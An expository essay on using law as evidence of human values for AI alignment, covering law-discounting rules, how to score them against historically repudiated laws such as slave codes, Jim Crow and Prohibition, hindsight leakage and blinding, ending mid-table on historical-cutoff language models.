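# Testing law-discounting rules against historical laws later repudiated

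## Law as evidence of human values and the case for discounting some of it

A law-discounting rule is a procedure for deciding how much a given law reveals about what people value. It gives less weight to laws that look captured by a narrow group, out of date or illegitimate, based on stated features of the law or of how lawmakers produced it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human goals and values, propose law as a source of those values. Critics answer that legislatures and courts have also upheld slavery, segregation and persecution. A discounting rule is an attempt to use law as a source of values while accepting that criticism. One way to check such a rule is to apply it to old laws that later generations have already judged.

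### Why read values from law

AI companies now mostly decide for themselves what to align their models with. They write a specification or "constitution" for a model, then train the model on human or AI-generated ratings until its outputs fit. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that this leaves decisions of great public consequence to company staff, with little public input. They propose aligning models partly with legal rules made by legitimate institutions. AI companies already make some use of law. Anthropic borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its original constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI tells its models in its specification to comply with applicable law.

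Nay had earlier made a bolder claim in *Law Informs Code* (2023), that law is a body of data about what a society wants and that a system can learn from it as it learns from other data. He compared law with other proposed sources, including surveys, volunteers who label situations as ethical or unethical, and (most commonly) the beliefs of the developers. He argued that democratic lawmaking, unlike these sources, has an authoritative way of combining the conflicting preferences of millions of people into one answer. Nay conceded that law partly reflects historically contingent political power and aggregates preferences imperfectly, but held that it offers the most legitimate picture of societal values available, "if properly parsed".

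The argument depends heavily on how the law is parsed. Nay's later *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* restates it and describes law as both an engine and a camera. People use law to steer society, and an observer can use it to see what they care about. In a footnote, Nay grants that ethics will have to guide AI where the law is silent or prejudiced.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) gives examples of the values an AI system could learn from law. It could learn from criminal law that ramming a slow driver on the freeway is unacceptable. It might conclude from spending and entitlement laws that society generally puts schooling for children ahead of schooling for adults, and local sports teams ahead of graffiti collectives. Boeglin quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who called the law "the witness and external deposit of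 our moral life."

Boeglin also gives practical reasons for preferring law to a moral theory. Law is workable, because judges and legislators have spent centuries patching it against real disputes, and because a court has to reach a decision. Philosophers can argue for ever about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five; a judge with that case on the docket cannot. Law is also learnable. Statutes state general principles, reported cases apply them to particular facts, and lawyers agree about what is legal more often than people agree about what is right. As a sign of this Boeglin notes that American appeals courts affirm over 90% of the district court decisions they review. (The figure probably flatters the agreement somewhat, since appeals courts defer to trial judges on many points.)

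Boeglin's remaining argument is that law has democratic legitimacy. People with rival ethical commitments fight through democratic politics over which values will bind everyone, and statutes record the results. Boeglin admits that American democracy has defects, among them a gerrymandered Congress and presidents who lose the national vote, but thinks they are small compared with the democratic shortcomings of any competing moral theory. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make much the same claim in *Law-Following AI*: the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but in a republic it exceeds that of any other single source of values. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that law has recognized sources, relatively precise wording and settled ways of resolving disputes, but say it is not a complete guide to moral behavior.

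Of these arguments, only legitimacy bears on whether a law is good evidence of what the people living under it value. Workability and learnability would hold almost as well for the law of an efficient dictatorship, which may also have clear rules and thousands of decided cases. Legitimacy varies between countries, periods and individual statutes. Boeglin, who supports using law as evidence of human values, limits his claim to democracies and worries that an AI might absorb the values of countries that embrace racial, religious or sex discrimination. He also notes that law can lag behind changes in society.

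### The objection from unjust law

An unjust law can mislead both about what is right and about what the whole population wanted. Someone who took every statute as sound evidence would conclude that, for long stretches of history, people valued owning other people. Some did, but the laws hardly reflected the values of the enslaved people they governed.

Kolt and colleagues treat the objection as an open question for their field. For laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, they answer that a robustly aligned AI system "will not comply". They find it harder to deal with laws that are not explicitly immoral but reflect or amplify existing inequalities. One example is an extractive tax that harms most of the population and whose legality nobody has challenged. Another is a tax that falls mainly on a minority too politically weak to fight it effectively through democratic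 processes. Here they cite John Hart Ely, the constitutional scholar who argued that American courts should step in when the political process shuts a minority out.

The second tax is a difficult case because its rates may not look oppressive and it may have been passed by the proper procedure. All taxes burden somebody, and losing a vote is an ordinary part of democracy. The problem is that one group loses every time, which an observer cannot see from the text of the statute. Voters usually correct bad taxes at the next election, but this group lacks the votes to do it.

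Kolt and colleagues see serious risks in the obvious remedy, which is to let the AI decide which laws deserve obedience. Such discretion could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and eventually erode the rule of law. They acknowledge that prosecutors and reviewing judges already exercise similar discretion, but they think building it into AI systems raises new questions. They are also uneasy about AI systems that never resist any law, because a world of such systems would have no room for civil disobedience. One possible response they raise is to treat international human rights as a minimum standard for domestic law.

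Boeglin is less troubled. If the critics are right that law is unrepresentative and props up unfair distributions of power, he says, the fix is surely to reform the law for everyone, and it is unclear why its flaws should give AI different rules from the ones people impose on themselves. He adds that some set of norms has to guide these systems, and almost any alternative, such as the tenets of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), runs into serious problems of workability and legitimacy.

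This argument is strong as a claim about conduct, since few people would want a machine to have exemptions that its owner lacks, but it is much weaker as a claim about evidence. Reform takes time, sometimes generations, and until it happens a bad statute remains in force and looks like any other law in the training data. Reform also depends on the people with votes, who may benefit from the bad law. And someone has to recognise that a law is flawed before anyone can fix it, which is the judgment in question.

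Perhaps only some laws should count. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask AI agents to obey every law, and they say they are uncertain where to draw the line. They give priority to foundational law, meaning central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They point out that it matters far more that an AI agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They think the case for law-following design is strongest where AI agents exercise government power. But they doubt that such agents should avoid every action that might prove unlawful, partly because legal systems seem to need some disobedience to develop.

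This ranking sorts laws by how much harm a violation would do. It was not meant to separate just laws from unjust ones, and it would do that badly because foundational law can be unjust too. The United States Constitution, for example, protected slavery until 1865.

### Discounting a law and disobeying it

Much of the difficulty eases once we separate deciding whether to comply with a law from deciding what to conclude from it about human values. Nay similarly distinguishes enforcing law on AI from using law as information.

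An AI system can obey a law without treating it as strong evidence of what people want. In a hypothetical coastal town, the Quay Trading Act allows only members of the fishmongers' guild to sell fish on the quay. An AI agent working for a boat owner outside the guild obeys the Act and sells the catch elsewhere. The town council then asks the same system to sketch a new market that residents would like. The system can give the Act full weight as evidence or discount it without breaking any law. If it gives the Act full weight, it will infer that residents want a closed trade. If it discounts the Act, it will look for better evidence, such as where people shop or what they said at public meetings.

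An AI system can also break a law without discounting it as evidence of human values. Kolt and colleagues mention a driver who exceeds the speed limit in a medical emergency, which lawmakers and the public implicitly endorse. An autonomous car might do the same and still treat the speed limit as excellent evidence that people value safe roads.

Discounting thus avoids much, but not all, of what Kolt and colleagues fear from AI that chooses which laws to follow, since giving a law low weight doesn't permit a system to break it. Law often leaves several lawful options open, and Boeglin suggests that a system might then look to the law for ethical guidance beyond what it strictly prohibits or promotes. The weights would then affect which option the system chooses. This is a reason to publish the discounting rule in advance, so that people can argue with it, instead of leaving each judgment to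 the system.

Discounting also doesn't settle the most serious cases, because whether to comply with a law is a separate question from how much weight to give it as evidence of human values. A system that gave a slave code no weight but still enforced it would be serving the slaveholders. Kolt and colleagues' answer to the compliance question does not depend on the weight a law is given.

### How a discounting rule works

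Formally, a law-discounting rule is a function that takes a list of enactment-time features, *x*, and returns a discount weight, *w*(*x*), between 0 and 1. Enactment-time features are facts about the law that an observer could have known on the day it was adopted. A weight of 1 means the law counts fully as evidence, and 0 means it doesn't count at all. Whoever runs the rule also fixes a threshold, *t*, in advance, and the rule flags a law when *w*(*x*) is less than *t*.

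Suppose the rule weights the Quay Trading Act by two features. The first is franchise breadth, the share of the adults governed by a law who could vote for those who made it. In this town, 6,000 of the 10,000 adults could vote, so the share is 0.6. The second is authorship. The rule multiplies by 0.5 if the group that profits from a law also drafted it, and by 1 otherwise. The guild's own lawyer wrote this bill, so the weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This is below the threshold of 0.4, so the rule flags the Act. If a neutral town clerk had written the same words, the weight would have been 0.6 and the rule would not have flagged it.

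One simple way to apply a weight such as 0.3 is through odds. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that residents want a closed fish trade, and thinks a town that wants one is four times as likely to pass such an Act as a town that does not. At full weight, the Act moves the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. At a weight of *w*, the analyst multiplies the starting odds by 4 to the power *w* instead. A weight of 0.3 gives a multiplier of about 1.5 and a probability of roughly 60%, while a weight of 0 gives a multiplier of 1 and leaves the probability at 50%. Discounting the Act therefore moves the estimate back towards 50%, but never implies that residents want the opposite of what the Act provides.

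The numbers in this rule are arbitrary, and small changes matter. If the penalty for self-interested drafting were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the weight would be 0.42 and the rule would not flag the Act. Anyone who can adjust these numbers after seeing which laws turned out badly can make almost any rule appear to work. Hindsight can distort the features in the same way. Suppose fish prices double within five years and the town repeals the Act. The score must not use either fact, because nobody could have known it on the day of the vote. Using them would be hindsight leakage, the entry of later knowledge or later moral judgment into a score that should rest on evidence from the time of enactment.

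### Scoring a rule against history

A retrospective test applies a rule to a past law, using only the information available at enactment, and then compares the result with the later verdict. The verdicts come from an answer key that lists each past law as either repudiated or moral progress, though people dispute some of the entries. The rule's result and the verdict together place each law in one of four categories.

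| | Law later repudiated | Law now seen as moral progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule flags it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Rule does not flag it** | Miss | Correct pass |

A law-discounting rule should be judged by its false alarms, the admired laws it discounts, as well as by its misses. A miss means that a system takes a persecuting statute as good evidence of human values, but a rule can avoid every miss by giving all laws a weight of 0. On a list of ten repudiated laws and ten admired ones, that rule scores ten hits and ten false alarms. It gives the same weight to a slave code as to the act that abolished slavery. A system that relied on it would learn nothing from law, even though the rule was meant to make law usable as evidence of human values.

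A fairer measure subtracts the share of good laws that a rule flags from the share of bad laws that it flags. Flagging everything scores 100% minus 100%, or zero. Flagging nothing also scores zero, and flagging by coin toss scores zero on average. A rule that flagged eight of the ten bad laws and three of the ten good ones would score 50 percentage points, which would make it useful.

A discounting rule also does harm when it flags laws that deserve weight. The laws that ended an abuse are some of the best evidence in the statute book that people came to reject it, and a system that discounts them loses that evidence. The risk is greatest when the rule tests for a feature that nearly all old laws share. If hardly any past legislature was accountable to most of the adults it governed, a strict test of franchise breadth will flag almost all old laws.

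No published study appears to have run such a test in full. Scoring real statutes requires working through the facts of each law, and a handful of famous cases can more easily show that a rule is bad than that it is good.

Each of the main candidate rules for discounting laws has a historical case that strains it. The Nuremberg race laws of 1935 strain the rule based on valid procedure, and the Reconstruction Amendments, which the United States adopted after its Civil War, strain the one based on coerced ratification. The Jim Crow statutes that segregated the American South test the rule based on franchise breadth, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 tests the one based on the exclusion of affected people. The rule based on resistance to a law can be tested against a longer record, from the rescue of fugitive slaves to the civil rights movement. National Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol,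 tests the rule based on interest-group capture, in which lawmaking is bent toward an organized group's aims and away from the public interest. Coverture, the doctrine that merged a married woman's legal identity into her husband's, tests the rule based on how old and widespread a law is. A last family of rules judges a law by its content instead of its origins.

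## Deciding which past laws count as repudiated and which as progress

Each historical law in the test must be labeled as repudiated or as progress, which requires criteria for assigning the labels. The usual signs of repudiation are repeal, constitutional amendment, judicial overruling, official apology and near-universal condemnation, but a law often shows some of these signs and not others.

### Marks that come apart

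Repeal is the easiest sign of repudiation to look up, but legislatures also repeal harmless laws that they no longer need, so repeal alone can't show that anyone thought a law unjust. In March 1942 Congress passed an act to enforce the military orders that removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress repealed it in 1976, as Greene notes in *The Anticanon* (2011), through the National Emergencies Act, a general overhaul of emergency powers. Congress apologized for the internment separately, in 1988, and the Supreme Court called it "morally repugnant" in 2018, a phrase that Rice (2023) cites in *Judicial Moral Prophecy*.

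Americans have used constitutional amendments to end both slavery and Prohibition, which few people would consider comparable. An amendment may therefore not be a stronger sign of repudiation than an ordinary repeal, even though it takes far more effort.

Courts can leave a universally condemned decision in place. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's practice of sterilizing people with intellectual disabilities. Rice observes that judges of all persuasions now find this abhorrent, yet the Court has never overruled the decision. Courts can also overrule a decision while the world still disagrees about the underlying question. In 2003 the Court overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, which had upheld a Georgia law against sodomy, and declared that the decision had been wrong from the start. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog,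 cites a 2020 Pew study in which 94% of Swedes but only 7% of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality.

Official apologies tend to come late, and they depend on politics. The House of Representatives apologized for slavery and Jim Crow by voice vote in July 2008, 143 years after abolition, according to JURIST's *US House apologizes for slavery, Jim Crow laws* (2008). The Senate passed its own version in June 2009. The text, U.S. Congress' *S. Con. Res. 26*, includes a disclaimer that nothing in it supports a claim against the United States. The House sent that version to a committee, where it died, so the two chambers never adopted a common apology. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Apologizing for the Enslavement and Racial Segregation of African-Americans* (2008), the sponsor, Steve Cohen, pointed out that Congress had already apologized for interning Japanese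 Americans. An analyst who relied on congressional apologies between 1988 and 2008 would therefore have listed internment as repudiated, but not slavery. Neither resolution goes through individual statutes, so an analyst must still interpret which laws the apologies cover.

Vote counts can understate how widely a practice is condemned, because countries may oppose a resolution or abstain for other reasons. In March 2026 the UN General Assembly declared the trafficking of enslaved Africans the gravest crime against humanity, by 123 votes to 3 with 52 abstentions, as Lederer (2026) reported in *It's time for slavery reparations, 'the gravest crime against humanity'*. Since 69% of the countries taking part voted in favor, an analyst who required 90% support to count a practice as repudiated would have to record slavery as an open question. Yet the United States, which voted no, and Britain and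 the European Union, which abstained, all condemned slavery in the debate. They objected to such things as reparations, applying international law retroactively and ranking atrocities against each other.

The best single test is probably the reason people now give for rejecting a law. If people who disagree about most of politics agree that the law was unjust, it belongs on the list, with the formal marks as supporting evidence. This takes more judgment than looking up a repeal date, so whoever builds the key should record the reason for each entry before scoring any rule.

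### Famous mistakes

A tester could skip this work by using an existing list. American lawyers have one, which Greene calls the anticanon. It consists of four Supreme Court decisions that any respectable constitutional argument has to reject. *Dred Scott* (1857) denied citizenship to Black Americans and protected slavery in the western territories. *Plessy* (1896) allowed segregated railway carriages, *Lochner* (1905) struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and *Korematsu* (1944) upheld the removal of Japanese Americans.

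Greene chose these cases by looking at how lawyers treat them, not by deciding which were worst. In 71 law review articles that discussed an anticanon or "antiprecedents", fifteen decisions were named, but only these four were named by more than two authors. Greene and an assistant also read the transcripts of 32 Supreme Court confirmation hearings. They found only six decisions that a successful nominee had said were wrong, and only these four had been disowned by more than one nominee.

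The anticanon is real, but it is a poor guide to how bad a decision was. *Lochner* appeared in 28 of the articles and *Dred Scott* in 22, while *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) appeared in one. In *Prigg* the Court threw out the conviction of a slave catcher who had seized Margaret Morgan and her two children and sold them into slavery. Morgan was probably not a fugitive, and her children certainly were not. Greene writes that *Prigg* could easily be called the worst decision the Court ever issued. He attributes membership of the anticanon to "historical happenstance". *Lochner* owes some of its notoriety to Justice Felix Frankfurter, who admired Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of the dissenters, and kept emphasizing the case more than its legal importance warranted.

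The anticanon, the set of decisions lawyers hold up as standing examples of what to avoid, is also fairly new. Magliocca (2011), in *The Search for Authority*, highlights Greene's finding that lawyers had no anticanon before the 1960s, though they thought some decisions were wrong. An answer key of repudiated laws should therefore be dated, since one built in 1950 from the opinions of leading lawyers would have been different.

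Using the anticanon to test rules about legislation can also mislead, because its members are court decisions, and two of the four struck statutes *down*. The law at issue in *Lochner* protected bakers from overwork, and the one in *Dred Scott* barred slavery from part of the western territories. Someone who marked every law in an anticanonical case as bad would get both backwards. Only *Plessy* and *Korematsu* supply a repudiated law. In a later essay, Greene adds that dwelling on these cases exaggerates the courts' role and hides the political culture that produced the decisions. An answer key made of statutes partly avoids this problem because it draws attention to what legislatures did.

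### Unjust laws and failed ones

People also abandon laws that they never came to think unjust. National Prohibition, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, fits this description more than it fits the first. The main complaint was that it didn't work. Americans kept drinking, bootleggers grew rich, and during the Depression governments wanted the tax revenue from alcohol. The amendment that repealed it let states stay dry, as Mississippi did until 1966, whereas the amendment that abolished slavery let no state keep it. Some opponents did attack Prohibition as an invasion of personal liberty, so this classification is a judgment about the main reason for repeal, not the only one.

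The line is not always this clear. Rice lists the rejection of primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, among settled moral verdicts, alongside the rejection of burning at the stake, but many people would call primogeniture merely outdated.

A law can reasonably count as progress if it ended or limited a practice on the unjust list and hardly anyone now wants to reverse it. The Blog of the APA notes that calling a change progress means things got better, though they may still be bad. So the Reconstruction Amendments can count as progress even though they left women without the vote.

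On these tests, the main historical cases come out as follows.

| Law | Label | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg race laws (1935) | Repudiated as wrong | Near-universal condemnation |
| Fugitive Slave Act (1850) | Repudiated as wrong | Abolition of slavery; House and Senate apologies |
| Jim Crow statutes | Repudiated as wrong | Federal civil rights laws; House and Senate apologies |
| Coverture | Repudiated as wrong | Broad agreement that wives are legal persons in their own right |
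| National Prohibition | Abandoned as unworkable | Repeal, with states free to stay dry |
| Reconstruction Amendments | Progress | Ended slavery; still in force |

The label on Prohibition can change a rule's score. Suppose a rule flags Prohibition and two of the four unjust laws but not the Reconstruction Amendments, which count here as a single entry. If the analyst counts Prohibition as repudiated, the rule has flagged three of the five repudiated laws with no false alarms and scores 60 percentage points. If the analyst sets Prohibition aside, the rule has flagged two of four and scores 50.

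A third treatment holds that Prohibition deserved its weight because it may have been quite good evidence of what people valued. Many Americans did want a sober country and were mistaken mainly about how to get one. On this view, the rule flagged two of the four bad laws and one of the two it should not have flagged, so its score is zero. The three treatments differ only in how they classify Prohibition. It seems fairest to set Prohibition aside and report it separately, because anticipating policy failure is a different task from detecting injustice.

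### Whether the key only records who won

A critic can object that all these verdicts come from the people who prevailed. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) has a skeptic argue that anyone who accepts present moral views will, almost by definition, find them closer to the truth than earlier views. Someone who grew up with the values of Virginia's planters before the Civil War would have classified the laws differently.

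One reply is that the planters were never the whole population. Enslaved people already knew that slavery was wrong, and many free people opposed it too. Later generations sided with the people in that dispute who had hardly any votes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who has studied the abolition of slavery, argues that power distorts the moral judgment of those who hold it and that resistance from the people they dominate can help correct it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher would judge a moral change by whether it could survive a well-informed discussion that included everyone affected, a test that slave codes would fail in any century.

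Some philosophers also point to the direction of change. Following John Stuart Mill, they ask which arrangement people prefer after living under both. Societies that have given up slavery rarely want it back. France is one exception, since it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. But the people whom Napoleon's government re-enslaved had also lived under both arrangements, and they fought the restoration.

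The Blog of the APA offers a more cautious defense, treating wide agreement as good but not conclusive evidence for a moral judgment. Where people disagree, as they do about homosexuality, a defender of one side needs what Bernard Williams called a theory of error, an explanation of why the other side went wrong. The defender may also try to show that one view arose in conditions that favor sound judgment. Nicholas Smyth, for example, argues that support for freedom of choice and equal opportunity rises with material security, education and contact with fellow citizens, conditions in which people also do better mathematics and science.

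Smyth's argument seems weaker for old laws than for modern surveys. Slaveholding legislators were often rich, well educated and well connected, yet they still passed laws upholding slavery. Anderson's explanation fits them better, because they did not have to answer to the people they owned.

Schwitzgebel outlines a way to test part of this with data. He imagines scoring each culture on 26 values, from -1 to +1, over several centuries or more. If values drift at random, no position should be hard to leave, and trends in one culture should not match trends in others. If societies slowly approach moral truth, cultures near certain positions should stay there, and cultures far away should move closer, with some setbacks. He notes that trends within a single culture may have momentum for decades or centuries, which makes comparisons between cultures more informative. He also accepts that a third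 force, such as capitalism, could create the pattern by pushing every society the same way without making any of them better.

The test is only an outline, and even a clear result would show convergence without showing that the view converged on was right. Still, a modest reading of the answer key may be enough for scoring discounting rules. On that reading, the key lists laws that people firmly rejected after long experience and argument, with more of the affected people taking part than when the laws passed. Those rejections are relevant to what humans value, whether or not they settle what is right.

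### Heeding the verdict in advance

Rice wants judges to predict these later verdicts and consider them when they rule. He argues that American judges regularly condemn their predecessors' decisions as shameful, paying little attention to how well the predecessors reasoned, so it would be odd for them to refuse to consider how their own rulings will look. Rice's model is Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented in *Plessy* and predicted that the decision would prove as pernicious as *Dred Scott*. Rice would use such predictions to supplement legal reasoning, not replace it, in the small class of cases where a moral disaster is possible.

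He responds to the objection that later opinion also changes by arguing that condemnation mostly lasts, even though ordinary policy swings back and forth. For example, no serious movement wants to take property rights away from married women. This durability also matters for an answer key, because a verdict that flipped every generation would be useless for scoring.

The strongest objection is that later opinion proves nothing. Rice quotes Judge J. Skelly Wright's view that the test of a justice's work must be "goodness, not a cynically defined success." Rice replies that once a society has settled a moral question, people stop distinguishing goodness from success. This is probably accurate as a description, but it doesn't answer Wright. If the defenders of segregation had won for good, their grandchildren would have stopped distinguishing the two as well. Rice's better reply is that no credible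 moral theory seems able to justify the practices Americans now regard as odious. However, that reply rests on moral argument, and the passage of time adds little to it.

Predicting what later generations will condemn is also hard. Rice concedes that people have often guessed wrong, and the forecasts he collects vary widely. Different writers expect posterity to be appalled by the death penalty, abortion clinics, and marriage. Harlan's dissent is famous because he turned out to be right, but anyone using contemporary warnings as a feature in a discounting rule would also have to count the failed ones, including warnings that desegregation or votes for women would bring ruin.

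### Laws that nobody remembers

The most serious weakness of the usual test cases is how they were selected. People remember slave codes and race laws because they were terrible, and abolition acts because they were admirable. Most of any statute book covers matters like tolls, drainage, dog licenses and the salaries of county clerks, and these laws are neither publicly repudiated nor celebrated. The fictional Quay Trading Act is just the sort of law that a discounting rule might have to weigh, but even if it were real, it would not appear in any collection of history's great injustices.

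A strict test of franchise breadth looks impressive on a list of infamous statutes. It would also flag the old drainage acts, but the list contains none, so these false positives don't show up. Adding celebrated reforms helps somewhat, but they are just as unusual as the infamous statutes, because they often passed in a crisis or against fierce opposition.

A better sample would start from the volumes of laws that legislatures publish after each session. An analyst could pick several legislatures and years and draw laws at random. One group of people would score each law's features without seeing the labels assigned by a second group, which would look up what became of each law. Most laws would need a fourth label, "unremarkable", and a good rule should not discount most of these. The sample would take a lot of work to code and might contain very few atrocities, so the analyst would probably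 have to add some known ones and report them separately.

Random sampling would still miss injustices that people have yet to recognize. *Prigg* shows that a cruel ruling can avoid notoriety for well over a century, and some laws may be classed as "unremarkable" only because nobody wrote the history of the people they hurt.

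## What could be known about a law on the day it was enacted

Enactment-time evidence must have been knowable on the day a law was adopted, but a scorer may find it in a modern database. For example, a vote that clerks recorded in 1850 counts even if it was not digitized until 1985, but a bribe that legislators took before voting does not count if it came to light thirty years later.

Counting only what could be known on the day of enactment can change a rule's score. The rule in the earlier example flagged the Quay Trading Act only because the guild's own lawyer had drafted it. Suppose the town learned this from a letter found decades later. An observer on the day of the vote would not have known who drafted the Act, so the rule would not have flagged it. Anyone who applies the rule to a new law will have no such letter, so the test should leave it out, even if the result may look wrong.

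### The evidence and when it begins

The table gives approximate starting dates for the United States.

| Evidence | Available from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Roll calls in Congress | 1789 | Voice votes leave no record of who voted which way |
| Suffrage rules | Colonial period | Practice can differ from the written rule |
| Turnout | 1820s, for most presidential elections | The number of eligible voters is an estimate |
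| Petitions to Congress | 1789 | Signing could be dangerous |
| Debates in Congress | 1789, with an official record from 1873 | Early reports are partial |
| Newspapers | Colonial period | Poor and enslaved people could rarely publish |
| Organized protest | Colonial period, mainly through newspapers | Editors ignored many protests |
| Lobbying disclosure | 1946 at federal level | The early law had wide loopholes |
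| Opinion polls | 1935 | Early samples left out many non-voters |

Lobbying disclosure and opinion polls begin too late for most of the historical cases. Massachusetts made lobbyists register in 1890, but Congress passed no general disclosure law until 1946, and it replaced that law with a stricter one in 1995. Before George Gallup began publishing national polls in 1935, magazines had run postal straw polls, but these reached only the people on their mailing lists. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reuses a 1936 polling question that asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money when her husband could support her.

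Only the later Jim Crow statutes among the main cases date from the American polling era, so a rule that depends on polls cannot be tested on the Fugitive Slave Act. A test of interest-group capture on Prohibition cannot use federal lobbying reports, because none existed then.

Petitions are probably the best substitute for polls, because people without votes could sign them. Women sent Congress large numbers of antislavery petitions in the 1830s, and the House responded with gag rules that kept it from considering such petitions between 1836 and 1844. An observer in 1850 would have known this. But enslaved people could seldom petition Congress safely, so an absence of petitions from them is not evidence that they consented.

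### What the datasets contain

The standard source for votes in Congress is Voteview, a website where users can view every congressional roll call in American history, according to its *About the project* page. An older archive, ICPSR's *United States Congressional Roll Call Voting Records, 1789-1990*, lists each member's votes, with the date, the totals, the bill number and a synopsis of the issue.

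These archives can include every roll call and still omit many laws, because the Constitution requires a recorded vote only if a fifth of the members present ask for one. Otherwise a measure can pass by voice vote, as the House apology for slavery did in 2008. Neither archive covers the state legislatures, which passed the Jim Crow statutes.

For suffrage, the main source is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an international project that measures political institutions in each country. Its main dataset starts in 1900. *Introducing the Historical Varieties of Democracy Dataset* (Knutsen, Teorell and colleagues, 2019) describes an extension with about 260 indicators for 91 polities, running from 1789 to 1920 in many cases.

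V-Dem's suffrage figure is the share of adult citizens with a legal right to vote, whereas franchise breadth is a share of all the adults a law governs, so a tester has to check how the coders treated enslaved people and resident foreigners. A national figure also doesn't show differences between states such as Massachusetts and Mississippi. Our World in Data (2025) republishes the figure as a percentage and extends it to years before today's countries were sovereign. It does this by identifying the historical entity each country belonged to, so a number listed under a former colony may describe the empire that ruled it.

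Maggie Blackhawk, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues built the Congressional Petitions Database to cover virtually every petition introduced in Congress from 1789 to 1949. It doesn't cover petitions to state legislatures, although separate projects have digitized some of those. For Britain, a digital corpus of Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, covers 1802 to 2023.

### How hindsight gets in

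Hindsight leakage can begin before anyone scores a law. A tester who has read about slave codes and race laws will tend to pick features that those laws share. Each score may then rest entirely on facts from the time, but the tester chose which facts to use knowing which laws were later repudiated.

Trying many features on a short list of laws can produce impressive results by luck. Without Prohibition, the answer key has four bad laws and one good one. Suppose a tester tries twenty yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with justice, each with a 50% chance of applying to any given law. A single feature has a 1 in 32 chance of flagging all four bad laws and not the good one. The chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 47%, and the tester could then report a perfect score for a meaningless rule. To guard against this, the tester can fix the features, as well as the threshold,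 before looking at the test cases.

Later records can also be mistaken for records from the time. The *Annals of Congress*, a common source for debates from 1789 to 1824, was compiled largely from newspaper reports by publishers who began the work in 1834. Editors also add notes to old books. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a collection of Chinese texts meant to date from before 1840, in which one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Library catalogues do not reliably catch such problems. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports 13 scans from collections of modern copyrighted editions among supposedly pre-1919 Polish documents, none of which the catalogue's date field had flagged.

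Some datasets mix facts from the time of a law with later estimates. The votes on Voteview are evidence from the time of enactment, but its ideology scores draw on each member's votes over a career, including votes cast after the law in question. About half the indicators in V-Dem's *Varieties of Democracy Dataset* come from documents such as constitutions, and the other half are ratings, typically by five experts. An expert who now rates American politics in 1850 knows that a civil war followed. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for differences between experts, but it can't remove a bias that all five share. The factual indicators are therefore safer for a retrospective test.

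The same difficulty affects whoever scores the laws. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth observe in *History LLMs* that a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot un-know the Holocaust and the Second World War. They say the same of modern language models and argue that no prompt can fully remove the problem.

### Blinding the scorers

Medical researchers often keep patients and doctors from knowing who received the real drug. A similar procedure for laws might go as follows.

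1. A researcher assembles a file on each law from records that predate its adoption, noting the date of every item.
2. An editor removes the law's title, the names of people and places, and anything about what happened afterwards. Calendar dates become distances from the vote, such as "three years earlier".
3. The editor restates the law in plain modern English, because the original phrasing can reveal the statute or the century.
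4. The researcher adds files on ordinary laws from the same legislature and decade, so that scorers can't assume every file contains an atrocity.
5. Two scorers record the features separately. Each then tries to name the law and says how confident they are.
6. Once the scores are final, someone else opens the answer key and reports the results separately for laws that the scorers recognized and laws that they did not.

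The procedure should work well for drainage acts, but less well for famous statutes, which a scorer can recognize from their content. Even without a title, a scorer would recognize a national ban on alcoholic drink adopted by constitutional amendment, or a law that classifies citizens by their grandparents' religion. The editor could write "a restricted product" or "an inherited trait" instead, but the scorer would then lose facts that some rules need, such as how heavily the law fell on the people it targeted.

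Recognizing a law would also inflate the rule's final score, because scorers may judge the features of an infamous law too harshly and those of a celebrated reform too leniently.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models could recognize old texts. It took 60 passages from 16 books published between 1831 and 1930, removed a name from each and asked the models to supply it. All 240 answers were wrong. But the study avoided well-known authors, because earlier research had found that models are most likely to memorize books that people often quote online. The result suggests that blinding could keep a model from recognizing an obscure county ordinance, but it would not be safe to assume the same for the Fugitive Slave Act, which people quote often.

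Yakura and colleagues note that instructing a modern model to pretend it is an earlier year, such as 1850, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when a question is only indirectly connected to a later event. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) argue in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that a model's prose still shows traces of the present whether the model is prompted with period examples or fine-tuned.

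### Language models with a historical cutoff

Another approach is to build a scorer that never had access to the verdict. Several groups have trained language models from scratch on text from before a chosen date. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
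| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 |
| Talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens of historical text |

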